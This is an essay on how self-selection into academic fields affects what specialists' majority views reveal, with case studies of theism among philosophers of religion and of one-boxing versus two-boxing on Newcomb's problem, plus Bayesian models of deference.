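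Tobia therefore wrote out a modern version of the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence by logic alone, and a mirror image of it that reaches the opposite conclusion. In both, a being has "maximal greatness" only if it is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and could not have failed to exist. Both also assume that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.

The argument for God starts from the premise that a maximally great being is possible. Such a being would have to exist in every possible situation, including the actual one, so it exists. The mirror argument starts from the premise that it is possible that no maximally great being exists. If such a being is missing from even one possible situation, it doesn't exist in any, so there is no such being. On the usual reading, both arguments are logically valid. People can reasonably disagree about which premise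 to accept, but not about whether only one of the arguments is valid.

Tobia recruited his participants through Prosblogion in 2013. The 64 who completed the survey had all studied philosophy or theology, and more than 70% had at least a master's degree. He asked them whether each argument's conclusion followed from its premises, and how strong they found the argument, from 1 to 10.

Among theists, 88% judged the argument for God valid, but only 65% said the same of the mirror argument. On average, theists rated the argument for God 2.4 points stronger than the mirror argument, while atheists rated the mirror argument 1.2 points stronger. Agnostics rated the two about equally. Neither education nor specialism explained the pattern, and Tobia found no sign that philosophers of religion were an exception.

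One could defend the strength ratings. Someone who already thinks that God exists has reason to accept that God's existence is possible, and to doubt that his non-existence is, so the argument for God will look stronger to them. But this doesn't explain the answers about validity, because whether a conclusion follows from some premises doesn't depend on whether the premises are true.

The experiment included only about ten atheists and ten agnostics. The gap in validity judgements was 10 percentage points in each of these groups, or about one person, so the results can't show whether atheists are more even-handed than theists. They also don't show how much belief affects judgements about arguments that specialists have worked on for years.

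Tobia adds that some religious philosophers use arguments to understand and defend a faith they already hold. The pattern would be less worrying in their case, because prior belief is a legitimate starting point for that purpose. But he thinks they can't then present the same arguments as independent evidence for God. Someone deciding whether to defer to them can't treat their agreement as independent evidence either, because they believed the conclusion before they turned to the arguments.

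### Draper and Nichols on bias

In *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, Draper and Nichols blame the field's partisanship on unconscious bias and loyalty to religious groups rather than on deliberate apologetics, which they think is uncommon. They also criticize philosophers of religion for being too combative, considering too few alternatives to traditional theism and naturalism (the view that nothing supernatural exists), and sometimes rejecting a position merely because it conflicts with scripture.

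Most of their evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters crime. Both sides criticized the studies that contradicted their views, and both became more convinced of those views after reading mixed evidence. In another, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The participants who knew most about politics chose to read arguments for their own side 70–75% of the time, and were among those whose views became most extreme. This is a problem for the argument from specialist opinion, which assumes that people who know more about a question judge it better.

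Philosophers of religion know a great deal about their subject and often care deeply about it, and some also have a lot to lose if they change their minds. Draper and Nichols compare them with metaphysicians who believe that objects are spread out through time as well as space. A metaphysician who gives up this theory doesn't risk her job or her marriage, but a philosopher at a religious college who stops believing in God may risk both.

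The participants in these experiments were not philosophers, and Draper and Nichols would like psychologists to test philosophers of religion directly. Lacking evidence either way, they don't claim that atheists in the field are any less biased. They also say that their diagnosis doesn't show which views are true.

Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, thinks Draper and Nichols have very little evidence from philosophers' own work. They accuse "many" philosophers of recklessly asserting that people can know God without evidence and that sin explains why others don't believe, but they give no names. Kraay points out that Alvin Plantinga and Peter van Inwagen, two of the best-known Christian philosophers to have discussed these ideas, officially claim only that the ideas may be true for all anyone knows. He also describes pressures against religious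 belief that Draper and Nichols leave out. He says many secular universities are hostile to work on religion, and leading general philosophy journals seldom publish it.

Kraay's reply weakens the textual part of the case more than the psychological part. Pressures against belief could cancel out a bias toward it, but they could also make the field more one-sided. If working on religion damages a career, people with a mild interest will give it up first, and those who remain will tend to care most about it.

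De Cruz is also less worried about prejudice than Draper and Nichols are. Only 18% of her respondents said that their views had changed little or not at all, and she takes this to show that most philosophers of religion respond to what they study. But mild changes are weak evidence of that. Someone who has found better reasons for what they already believed has not tested the belief much, and a Christian who has become less sure about a particular doctrine may be just as sure that God exists. About a quarter of the sample (35 people) reported a larger change, either between belief and non-belief or from one religious view to another.

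De Cruz worries that the field considers so few options. She imagines someone who solves a puzzle by choosing among three answers, then finds that pages are missing from the book and there were 30 answers. However carefully they chose, they should now be less confident. Philosophers of religion mostly weigh Christianity, or a general belief in one God, against naturalism, and hardly any defend polytheism or Jain religious ideas. A survey question that offers theism and atheism has the same limitation.

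### Views that go with theism

In the first PhilPapers survey, philosophers of religion differed from other philosophers on several questions connected with God. They were more likely to believe in libertarian free will, which requires that people's choices are not determined in advance, and to deny that the mind is entirely physical. They were also more likely to accept the A-theory of time, on which there is an objective difference between past, present and future.

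Some critics use this as a reason to distrust them. They think that the A-theory conflicts with relativity, and that people who hold all three views trust common sense too much and science too little. If so, their arguments for God are likely to have the same fault. But this argument only works for someone who already has good reason to think the three views are wrong. A reader with no opinion about time or free will would have to trust one group of specialists over another, which is the problem they started with.

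This cluster of views, like these specialists' opinions on abortion and capitalism, suggests that their theism is part of a wider outlook. But in this case a theist could answer that the views are logically connected, since someone convinced that an immaterial God exists has less reason to think that minds must be physical.

### Feser's case for the specialists

Feser thinks most philosophers of religion are theists because they understand the arguments best. As support, he cites the specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy in the 2009 survey. Of these, 29.4% accepted or leaned toward theism, twice the figure for all respondents, and only 41.1% accepted or leaned toward atheism. Among those with a firm view, theists and atheists were tied. Feser suspects that medievalists alone would have been closer to the philosophers of religion, since Renaissance specialists are often more interested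 in what came after the Middle Ages.

Medievalists may be as self-selected as philosophers of religion. Medieval philosophy is full of theology, and a Catholic who admires Thomas Aquinas has an obvious reason to study it. Medievalists might have been a useful test if they had come to the arguments about God by accident, for example through an interest in the history of logic.

Feser makes a better point about non-specialists. He quotes Quentin Smith, an atheist philosopher who thought the great majority of naturalists held their view without justification. According to Kraay, Smith believed most of them either did not know the best arguments for theism or could not answer them. In a separate study of how philosophers react to religious disagreement, De Cruz found that atheists outside the philosophy of religion were more likely than theists or agnostics to assume they were better placed to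 judge religious questions than people who disagreed with them. She found no such pattern among philosophers of religion.

Even if self-selection entirely explains the theist majority among philosophers of religion, most atheist philosophers may still never have looked closely at the arguments. If they haven't, the opinion of the profession as a whole is weak evidence for atheism, but it doesn't follow that theism is any more likely.

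Some philosophers fit Feser's account. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* names Feser and Antony Flew, for decades one of Britain's best-known atheists, as people who became theists through studying arguments for God, and its author claims to be another. De Cruz's 13 converts include at least one more. These cases show that arguments can change a specialist's mind, but nobody can say how often they do without knowing how many people studied the same arguments and remained atheists.

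### Whether atheist philosophers are self-selected too

The essay also attributes the atheist majority in philosophy to historical accident and selection. For most of the history of Western philosophy, from Plato to Leibniz, the leading figures believed in some kind of God. The essay blames the change on growing affluence and on movements such as Marxism and logical positivism (the doctrine that untestable statements, including religious ones, are meaningless), which it says made traditional theology unfashionable without refuting it. If philosophy courses also drive religious students away, as the essay conjectures, that would explain why the profession has stayed secular.

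The near-unanimous belief in God among philosophers in earlier centuries may be as suspect as any modern majority, because they lived in societies where almost everyone was religious and denying God could be dangerous. They also lacked some of the evidence that later philosophers had, such as Darwin's explanation of why living things look designed.

The claim that the profession discourages people with religious interests has more support. Kraay reports that jobs in the philosophy of religion are so hard to get that supervisors routinely advise graduate students to play down, hide or give up their interest in the field. He gives no figures, and nobody has studied the whole profession the way De Cruz studied one part of it.

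Her survey offers slight evidence that selection is not the only cause. People who had lost their faith often did so as undergraduates, when they came across philosophical objections to it. If that is common among philosophy students, some of the profession's atheism comes from learning, or at least from the influence of teachers and textbooks. The essay's defenders can answer that standard textbooks present the classical arguments for God so badly that students never see them in a convincing form, as one commenter complained. Settling the matter would require recording what students believe before their first philosophy course and asking them again years later, including those who gave the subject up.

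## Decision theorists and Newcomb's problem

Most philosophers of religion had a view about God before they studied the arguments, but hardly anyone grows up with a view on Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about taking one box or two. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, still answer it differently from other philosophers, and childhood beliefs are a much less likely reason than in philosophy of religion. But a second group that has thought hard about the problem, centred on the online forum LessWrong, mostly gives the opposite answer to the decision theorists.

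### One box or two

A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left that box empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this.

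| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb thought of the puzzle in 1960 but never published it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick did so in 1969. Nozick wrote, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that people split almost evenly and that each half thought the other was being silly. Benford (2010), who published several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a "God-like being".

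The case for one box is that one-boxers nearly always end up rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, the average winnings are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxers would still win more on average with a much less accurate predictor, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time.

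The case for two boxes is that the money is already in place. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The player gains $1,000 either way, and nothing the player does now can change what the predictor did. Let q be the probability that the million is in the box. Then the average winnings are:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
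- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The two calculations use different probabilities. The first follows evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the opaque box, so the million is 99% likely to be there if the player takes one box and 1% likely if the player takes both. The second follows causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice can cause, so q is the same for both choices.

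Causal decision theorists often defend their approach with a medical example. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Giving up smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene but wouldn't change whether one has it, so someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop. On this view, a player who leaves the $1,000 behind makes the same mistake as a smoker who quits to avoid having the gene.

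### Why most decision theorists take both boxes

The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares answers from the 2009 PhilPapers survey and LessWrong's 2012 survey. The last column leaves out everyone who didn't pick a side.

| Group | One box | Two boxes | Share choosing two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 40 | 35 | 47% |
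| Philosophy faculty | 198 | 292 | 60% |
| Decision theorists among the faculty | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| LessWrong users | 726 | 78 | 10% |

The first three rows fit a learning effect. People who have studied more philosophy are more likely to take both boxes, and the argument for doing so is less obvious than the appeal of a million dollars. Specialists probably don't favor two-boxing because they misread the puzzle. In the comments on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, one person suggests that two-boxers hope to outwit the predictor. Another replies that academic decision theorists all understand that the set-up rules this out, and still take both boxes more often than other people do.

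But the rows describe different people, so the pattern could also arise if one-boxers lost interest and left. The undergraduates were volunteers, and about two-thirds of those who responded didn't pick a side. Among philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys, the share choosing two boxes fell only slightly, from 35.0% in 2009 to 33.5% in 2020, and the share choosing one box fell from 23.1% to 21.7%. So here too, any learning effect probably comes earlier, during a philosopher's training.

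That is also when teachers have the most influence. If most people who teach decision theory take both boxes, their students will hear the causal argument at its best, and they will hear the reply from someone who thinks the reply fails. As Goldman's point about gurus implies, if a student would have adopted whichever theory the supervisor held, the student's agreement adds no evidence beyond the supervisor's opinion. The dialogue *Newcomb University* satirizes this kind of training. In it, children, animals and first-year students keep their fingers out of some strange electrical outlets and never get a shock. Only the "shock-avoidance experts", who have studied causal decision theory, put their fingers in, and they get shocked.

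People who like formal causal reasoning may also be more likely to go into decision theory. A liking for formal work in general doesn't seem to be enough to explain the lead for two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, another LessWrong post, breaks down the answers from leading departments by speciality. Two-boxing led by 50 percentage points among 22 decision theorists, but by only 17 points among 58 logicians and 5 points among 19 philosophers of mathematics. A liking for causal reasoning explains this better. About 71% of the decision theorists thought of causes as things that make a difference to what happens, an idea that causal decision theory relies on, compared with 39% of all philosophers in those departments. However, only 14 decision theorists answered the question, and they could have picked up the idea by studying the theory.

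Religious upbringing could still have an indirect effect. In 2009 atheists were slightly more likely than theists to take both boxes (a correlation of 0.125), perhaps because someone who believes in an all-knowing God finds it easier to defer to the predictor. But this can't explain much of the gap between decision theorists and other philosophers, because in the leading departments in 2020, 14% of decision theorists were theists, compared with 13% of philosophers overall.

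### The opposite majority on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of its early material, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on existential risk from AI. Decision theory interests this community partly because one program can find out what another will do by running a copy of it. In a comment on the first LessWrong post, one user says Newcomb's problem seemed like a contrived trick until they started thinking about AIs that could simulate a person accurately.

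In 2012, 90% of LessWrong users who picked a side chose one box. In a separate poll by the post's author, 77% said they were at least 80% confident in one-boxing, and a majority said at least 99%. The author had wondered whether many one-boxers were hedging. Someone who thinks two-boxing is probably right might still take one box, since they would lose only $1,000 if one-boxing is wrong and could gain nearly a million if it is right. The poll is weak evidence against this, because people who are 99% confident have little need to hedge.

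Most people who answered the LessWrong survey were not specialists, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with the figure for academic decision theorists. It would be fairer to compare those academics with the few people around LessWrong and MIRI who research decision theory. They mostly favour one-boxing too, but no poll counts them separately.

Most academic decision theorists favor two-boxing, while most researchers around MIRI favor one-boxing. At least one of these majorities is wrong despite years of study, so something other than study leading people to the truth must explain it. A reader who knew only one of the groups could easily have taken its majority view for expert knowledge.

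The groups might partly be answering different questions. Academic decision theorists usually ask which choice is rational for a player already in front of the boxes. People who think about designing AI tend to ask which decision procedure is best to have. There is much less disagreement on the second question. According to a commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, accepts that its followers would want to turn themselves into one-boxers if they could. But the two groups still give opposite advice to a player in front of the boxes.

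### How each group explains the other's mistake

Causal decision theorists think one-boxers mistake a sign of the million for a cause of it. They say one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrational choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so Schwarz thinks that is the rational choice. He accepts that almost all players who take one box leave with a million, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

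Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, treat the same fact as an objection to causal decision theory. They judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well it turns out for the person who follows it. Their alternative, functional decision theory, tells players to choose as if they were deciding what their decision procedure does everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's model of them. On this view, taking one box goes with that box being full, although the choice causes nothing in the past.

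Two-boxers reply that the problem is unfair because anyone can invent a predictor that punishes the followers of some theory, and this doesn't make the theory any worse. A comment on the first LessWrong post, defending an earlier theory in the same family, answers that a problem would be unfair if causal decision theorists did worse in it than others who made the same choice. Newcomb's predictor treats everyone who takes both boxes alike, whatever their reasons.

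This reply shows that the predictor doesn't discriminate between theories, but it doesn't show that a predictable inclination to take one box makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are full. The two sides disagree about whether to assess the rationality of single acts or of the procedures that produce them, and counting how many one-boxers become millionaires won't settle that.

Members of the LessWrong community have also offered psychological explanations. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls academic decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem. Its author guesses that exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy makes people more likely to take both boxes, but notes that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality don't fit this guess. They favoured two boxes by 31 points, although only 13 answered. A commenter on the earlier post thinks two-boxing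 flatters people who see themselves as rational, because they can feel that they lost the million for being right.

Another theory is that academics identify with their bodies and LessWrong users with the algorithm that their brains run. The survey counts against this because two-thirds of the 18 decision theorists who answered said that personal identity depends on psychology, compared with 44% of all philosophers in the same departments. But these decision theorists may not have applied their view to Newcomb's problem.

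Self-selection may also help explain why most LessWrong users favor one-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* notes that nearly all the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and suggests that social pressure may have contributed. Its author favors one-boxing and expects that new graduate students would move toward it if they read the relevant work in computer science. But the author doubts that this would turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into a majority of nine to one for one-boxing. Commenters mentioned Yudkowsky's influence, and one described LessWrong users as a self-selected group.

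### Asking people before and after they study

None of these surveys recorded what people thought when they first heard of the problem. To find out, researchers would have to follow students from before they studied the subject, and newcomers to LessWrong from when they joined, as they would to study atheism among philosophers.

If future decision theorists already favoured two boxes much more than their classmates did, and few of them changed their minds, that would point to selection. If they started out like everyone else and later moved toward two boxes, that would point to their training. In that case, a study could compare students whose teachers held different views. If students mostly ended up agreeing with their teachers, whichever view the teachers held, the specialist majority would be weak evidence for two-boxing. If one-boxers' students also moved toward two boxes, the causal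 argument would be the more likely explanation.

People's first answers might not fit either theory neatly. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, they disagreed about the answer, but few of the one-boxers reasoned like evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that case, because the player can already see the money. The students were thinking about what they would want to commit to, which is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares.

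A test of a language model before and after training shows that training can change views without providing better arguments. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning, which rewards some choices over others. They used games in which cooperating with a near-copy of oneself can earn a higher reward than defecting. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. People learn differently, but rewards can affect them too, and a graduate student who disagrees with everyone in a small field may have a harder time finding a job.

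The most informative group would be people who had properly studied both the academic literature and the work from LessWrong and MIRI. If one-boxers often changed their minds after reading the academic work, and two-boxers rarely did after reading the work from LessWrong and MIRI, that would be some evidence for two-boxing, while the reverse would be some evidence for one-boxing.

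## How much a self-selected majority should move an outsider

Without before-and-after studies, an outsider usually has only the specialists' answers to go on. How far those answers should move the outsider depends on how likely the specialists would be to give them if the answers were wrong. Self-selection can be strong enough that even a unanimous field provides no evidence.

### A thousand readers

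Suppose a thousand people read an argument. If it is sound, meaning its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, it persuades 30% of them. If it is unsound, it persuades 10%. Everyone it persuades takes up the subject professionally, and no one else does.

The field ends up with 300 members if the argument is sound and 100 if it isn't, and they all accept the argument in both cases. Unanimity therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an outsider who learns only that the field is unanimous should not change their confidence in the argument.

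The opinion of one reader picked at random from the thousand is more useful. If the argument persuaded her, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3. An outsider who began by giving the argument a 20% chance of being sound (odds of 1 to 4) should now put the odds at 3 to 4, or 43%. If she rejected it, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 0.78, which is weak evidence against the argument. If the argument persuaded three out of ten random readers, the combined ratio is 3³ × 0.78⁷, or about 4.6 in its favour. If it persuaded only one of the ten, the combined ratio is about three to one against it.

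The persuaded reader might well be a member of the field, but what matters is how the outsider found her. An outsider who polls the field is bound to find a believer, which isn't true of one who draws a name from the list of readers.

These ratios apply to the argument and not directly to its conclusion, which could be true even if the argument fails. If the outsider gives the conclusion a 50% chance in that case, learning that the reader was persuaded raises the outsider's probability for the conclusion only from 60% to 71%.

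An outsider usually doesn't know how many people read the argument and left. A unanimous field of 100 could be what remains of 333 people who read a sound argument or of 1,000 who read an unsound one.

### Sceptics, prior believers and colleagues

Real fields contain some dissenters. Suppose a few of the unconvinced readers also enter the field, perhaps to refute the argument. The table shows how this changes the field, and how much an outsider learns from finding that one randomly chosen specialist accepts the argument.

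| Who enters | Believers in the field if the argument is sound | Believers if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio of one believing specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only convinced readers | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Convinced readers and 5% of the unconvinced | 90% | 69% | 1.3 |
| Convinced readers and 20% of the unconvinced | 68% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Convinced readers, 5% of the unconvinced, and 200 people who already believed the conclusion | 93% | 87% | 1.07 |

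The ratio would reach 3 only if unconvinced readers entered the field as often as convinced ones. When 5% of unconvinced readers enter, a specialist picked at random has a 31% chance of being a sceptic if the argument is unsound and a 10% chance if it is sound. Sceptics in the field are therefore rare, but each one is stronger evidence about the argument than any one believer.

A field in which just over two-thirds accept the argument could have a sound argument and many sceptical recruits, or an unsound argument and few. To tell these apart, an outsider has to know the entry rates:

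believers ÷ sceptics in the field = (readers persuaded ÷ readers not persuaded) × (believers' entry rate ÷ sceptics' entry rate)

The 200 prior believers in the last row would have joined regardless of how good the argument was. They make the field larger and more united, but an outsider can now learn almost nothing from one member's belief.

By the same formula, selection alone would explain the 2020 gap in views about God if theists were about seventeen times as likely as atheists to enter the philosophy of religion. This assumes that other philosophers resemble the people who might have entered the field. De Cruz's counts of what these specialists originally believed imply that theists were about thirteen times as likely to enter.

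Specialists also influence one another. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017), which recommends deferring to experts on almost everything, compares people's judgements to readings from a poor thermometer. If each reading errs independently, the average of ten has about a third of the error of one, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. The average improves much more slowly when the judgements depend on one another. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay reports a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each announces a mixture of their own observation and the crowd's average so far, and the more they rely on the crowd, the more slowly the average approaches the truth. If everyone after the first person gives the crowd 80% of the weight, a hundred guesses are about as accurate on average as five independent ones.

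Lewis describes how this happens in ordinary conversation. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, and Beatrice and Charlie would each say 40% on their own, so the average of the three is 53%. But if Beatrice talks to Adam first and moves to 60%, Charlie will hear 80% and 60%, average them with his own 40%, and settle on 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis recommends that people report both what they would think on their own and what they think after taking everyone else into account. Surveys of philosophers rarely collect the two separately.

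### Beliefs with an irrelevant cause

An outsider has to decide how much weight to give a specialist's belief, whereas most of the debate about irrelevant influences concerns whether the specialist should keep that belief after learning where it came from.

Cohen noticed that graduate students at Oxford were more likely than those at Harvard to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some statements are true by meaning alone. A student who picked Oxford for its better scholarship might have held the opposite opinion if Harvard had offered more money.

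Philosophical training doesn't remove such influences. De Cruz describes experiments in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people, including philosophers with graduate degrees, about killing one person to save five, in one case by pushing a man off a footbridge and in another by flipping a switch that diverts a trolley. Philosophers who read the footbridge case first were less likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The order of the cases has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true, yet it affected philosophers' answers even when the experimenters encouraged them to reflect.

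Roger White, another philosopher, is very skeptical of beliefs that depend heavily on such accidents. He thinks a given body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim, a position called uniqueness. He compares the accident of having religious parents to swallowing a pill that randomly produces either a belief or its opposite. Someone who learned she had taken the pill could hardly go on trusting the belief. If the comparison holds, the Oxford student should lose much of her confidence in the distinction, unless she has some reason to think Oxford was more likely to lead her to the right view.

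De Cruz thinks the comparison goes too far. Religious and political beliefs form over many years from many influences and are closely connected to a person's other beliefs, while a belief from a pill would be unconnected to them.

Miriam Schoenfield and Katia Vavova reject uniqueness, holding that people can sometimes respond rationally to the same evidence in more than one way, as scientists do when they weigh the same sources differently. On this view, the Oxford student need not give up her opinion when she learns that her university shaped it. But Schoenfield accepts that such a discovery should often lower a person's confidence. De Cruz describes a voter who comes to believe that immigrants are swamping her country, and then learns that a political campaign had picked her out as anxious and sent her fake news. Vavova asks whether the discovery gives a person good independent reason to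 think that she is mistaken. The voter has such a reason, because the campaign's methods produce false beliefs. The Oxford student has one only if she can show, without using the arguments she learned at Oxford, that its teaching was likely to mislead her.

This latitude helps the specialist much more than it helps an outsider. Suppose the evidence permits both answers, and a student's choice of university determines which one they adopt. Everyone at both universities may then be perfectly rational, but an outsider can learn from each majority only where its members studied.

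People who disagree with those around them can be better evidence than people who agree. Suppose that 25% of Harvard students would accept the distinction if it were real and 10% would if it were not. A student who accepts it then gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, while one who rejects it, as the department does, gives a ratio of 0.83, which is only weak evidence against the distinction.

De Cruz similarly separates the believer from the field. Almost everyone in Afghanistan is Muslim and almost everyone in Papua New Guinea is Christian, so most believers would probably have had another religion if they had grown up elsewhere. She argues that this should not in itself worry an individual believer, but thinks it matters more for the philosophy of religion as a whole, because it narrows the range of views considered.

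### Disagreeing with people who know more

Someone with a reason to discount a majority may still be wrong to keep an opposing view. Frances, in *Philosophical Renegades*, starts with a person who learned at school that Jupiter has fewer than ten moons. He then hears that a large share of professional astronomers, working independently, now accept that it has more than 200. He has no evidence the astronomers don't have, but assumes they have made a mistake. Frances calls someone who keeps a belief in this position a renegade, and thinks philosophers are often renegades about subjects outside their speciality.

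Frances's argument relies on evidence that evidence exists. If Sherlock Holmes investigates at length and says the butler did it, someone who has seen none of the clues still has good reason to think Holmes found some. Likewise, if a large body of well-informed philosophers rejects a view, they probably have strong arguments against it. Frances concludes that a renegade who still holds an ordinary philosophical opinion of this kind is unjustified, unless they have something that outweighs the experts' rejection. He is less sure about common-sense beliefs, such as that there are baseballs, which some metaphysicians deny.

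The argument applies only when the renegade knows that the people who disagree are better informed, at least as careful and "no more relevantly biased". Their number and independence also matter. Frances is impressed when 90% of 10,000 specialists agree, but not when five out of six do. The larger group's agreement would be much less impressive if the 10,000 were one specialist and his 9,999 clones.

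A self-selected field can fail the requirements about bias and independence. Frances imagines an atheist who admires Christian philosophers' work on the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in one. If he thinks they are more biased about religion than he is, he won't count them as his superiors, and the argument doesn't apply to him. The example of the thousand readers gives a more exact reason. Holmes's verdict is evidence because he probably wouldn't have blamed the butler without good clues, but the unanimous field would exist even if its argument were bad.

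This lets the atheist avoid the argument's conclusion but gives him no support for atheism. It is also easy to overuse. Frances thinks philosophers who dismiss whole areas of their subject to avoid deferring to anyone make a worse mistake than the renegades do.

He points out that some specialists reached their views against their own inclinations. Timothy Williamson set out to refute epistemicism and ended up defending it. Epistemicism holds that there is an exact sum at which a person becomes rich, although nobody can know what it is. If 2% of people who start out hostile to a view would accept it if it were false, and 20% would if it were true, then each convert is evidence for the view with a likelihood ratio of 10. But a famous convert is also a selected case, so an outsider needs to know how many others set out to refute epistemicism and still reject it.

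An outsider often faces well-informed people on both sides. Frances, in *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, says that for almost any interesting philosophical claim he can name two people who know more than he does and disagree with each other. This makes suspending judgement seem like the reasonable response, and the philosopher Jason Brennan recommends it to everyone outside philosophy. Paár objects that such advice is itself a disputed philosophical claim, so anyone who follows it should suspend judgement about the advice too.

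### Deferring to selected experts

Lewis asks for more deference than Frances does. He thinks people should base their confidence in a claim almost entirely on the opinions of those who judge it as well as they do or better, and give their own view no more weight than anyone else's. If two equally good judges of trees put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%, an outsider should say 60%, and Lewis argues that the two judges should too. When experts know much more than an outsider, he compares the outsider's opinion to a sundial beside an atomic clock.

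Anyone who wants to explain away the experts' views has to answer Lewis's question: "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but so do amateurs with opinions about economics, and economists know more. Even if philosophers' views on consciousness are worthless, people outside universities who have thought hard about the subject may still be better judges of it than the critic.

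Lewis nevertheless discounts philosophers of religion. He puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He sets aside most of the support from these specialists because of selection, and most of the support from the general public because people don't form their belief in God independently. That leaves mainly the tendency of more intelligent and better-informed people to be atheists. He doesn't go much below 10% because some very thoughtful people are religious.

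Lewis's answer depends heavily on which groups he corrects. Well-educated people also learn from one another, and he doesn't say how much he discounts them for that. He admits that judgements about selection and independence leave room for "fudge factors" that let people reach the answer they already wanted.

For hard cases, he suggests looking at what happens when groups talk to each other. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have denied that a bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said it could. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could still ask whether explosives experts who met the physicists came to agree with them, or the reverse. Which way people changed their minds is better evidence than the size of either group, provided the outsider also hears about those who met the other side and weren't convinced.

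### Absent philosophers

The readers who walked away resemble the people in an argument by Nathan Ballantyne. Many people in other careers could have become philosophers, and some philosophers died young. *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci 2012) describes a version of the argument that Pigliucci heard at a conference. Ballantyne said that if such people had examined a philosopher's best arguments for some view, they would very likely have given her a reason to abandon it, so she should take seriously the possibility that her view isn't rational.

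One objection is that absent philosophers would also have produced new arguments in a philosopher's favour. In a review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl (2020) gives the reply that she wouldn't know whether the imagined objections or defences were better, and that this uncertainty alone should make her less confident. Fantl isn't convinced that this holds in general. Someone who can't find the error in a trick proof that 2 = 1 can still be sure that it contains one, because the other evidence against the conclusion is so strong. Similarly, a philosopher's total evidence might outweigh objections that nobody has made.

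Pigliucci's complaint was "so what?" Nobody can consult people who don't exist, so philosophers can only keep answering the objections that real people raise.

Both replies are weaker when the field is self-selected. Philosophers who died young were probably a mixed group, so philosophy may have lost good defences along with good objections. In the example, the people missing from the field are all readers whom the argument failed to convince, so the field is more likely to be missing objections than defences. These readers also exist, so someone could ask them for their objections.

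Lewis passes on a suggestion by Pablo Stafforini that would make a start. A person with an unorthodox view and a sceptic pay an expert to read the case for that view, and the two bet the fee on whether the expert changes their mind. An outsider could do this on a larger scale by paying randomly chosen philosophers to study the best arguments for and against God and recording what each thought before and afterwards. The results would be closer to the ratio of 3 than to the ratio of 1. Some would refuse, but the outsider would at least know how many.

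### The people who stayed out

Philosophers outside a field aren't a neutral standard for judging specialists, because self-selection affects them too. In the example, everyone the argument convinced has entered the field, so a survey would find that all specialists accept it and no one else does, whether or not it is sound. The outsiders' unanimous lack of belief therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, just as the specialists' unanimous belief does. Adding 9,000 philosophers who never read the argument would make the majority against it look far more impressive, but they have no opinion of it.

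Some people stay out of a field because they find its main claim implausible before they have read much about it. Frances suggests that philosophers who strongly dislike theories that contradict common sense avoid the subjects where such theories are popular. If so, they will be over-represented everywhere else, and a poll of the rest of the profession will make common sense look better supported than it is.

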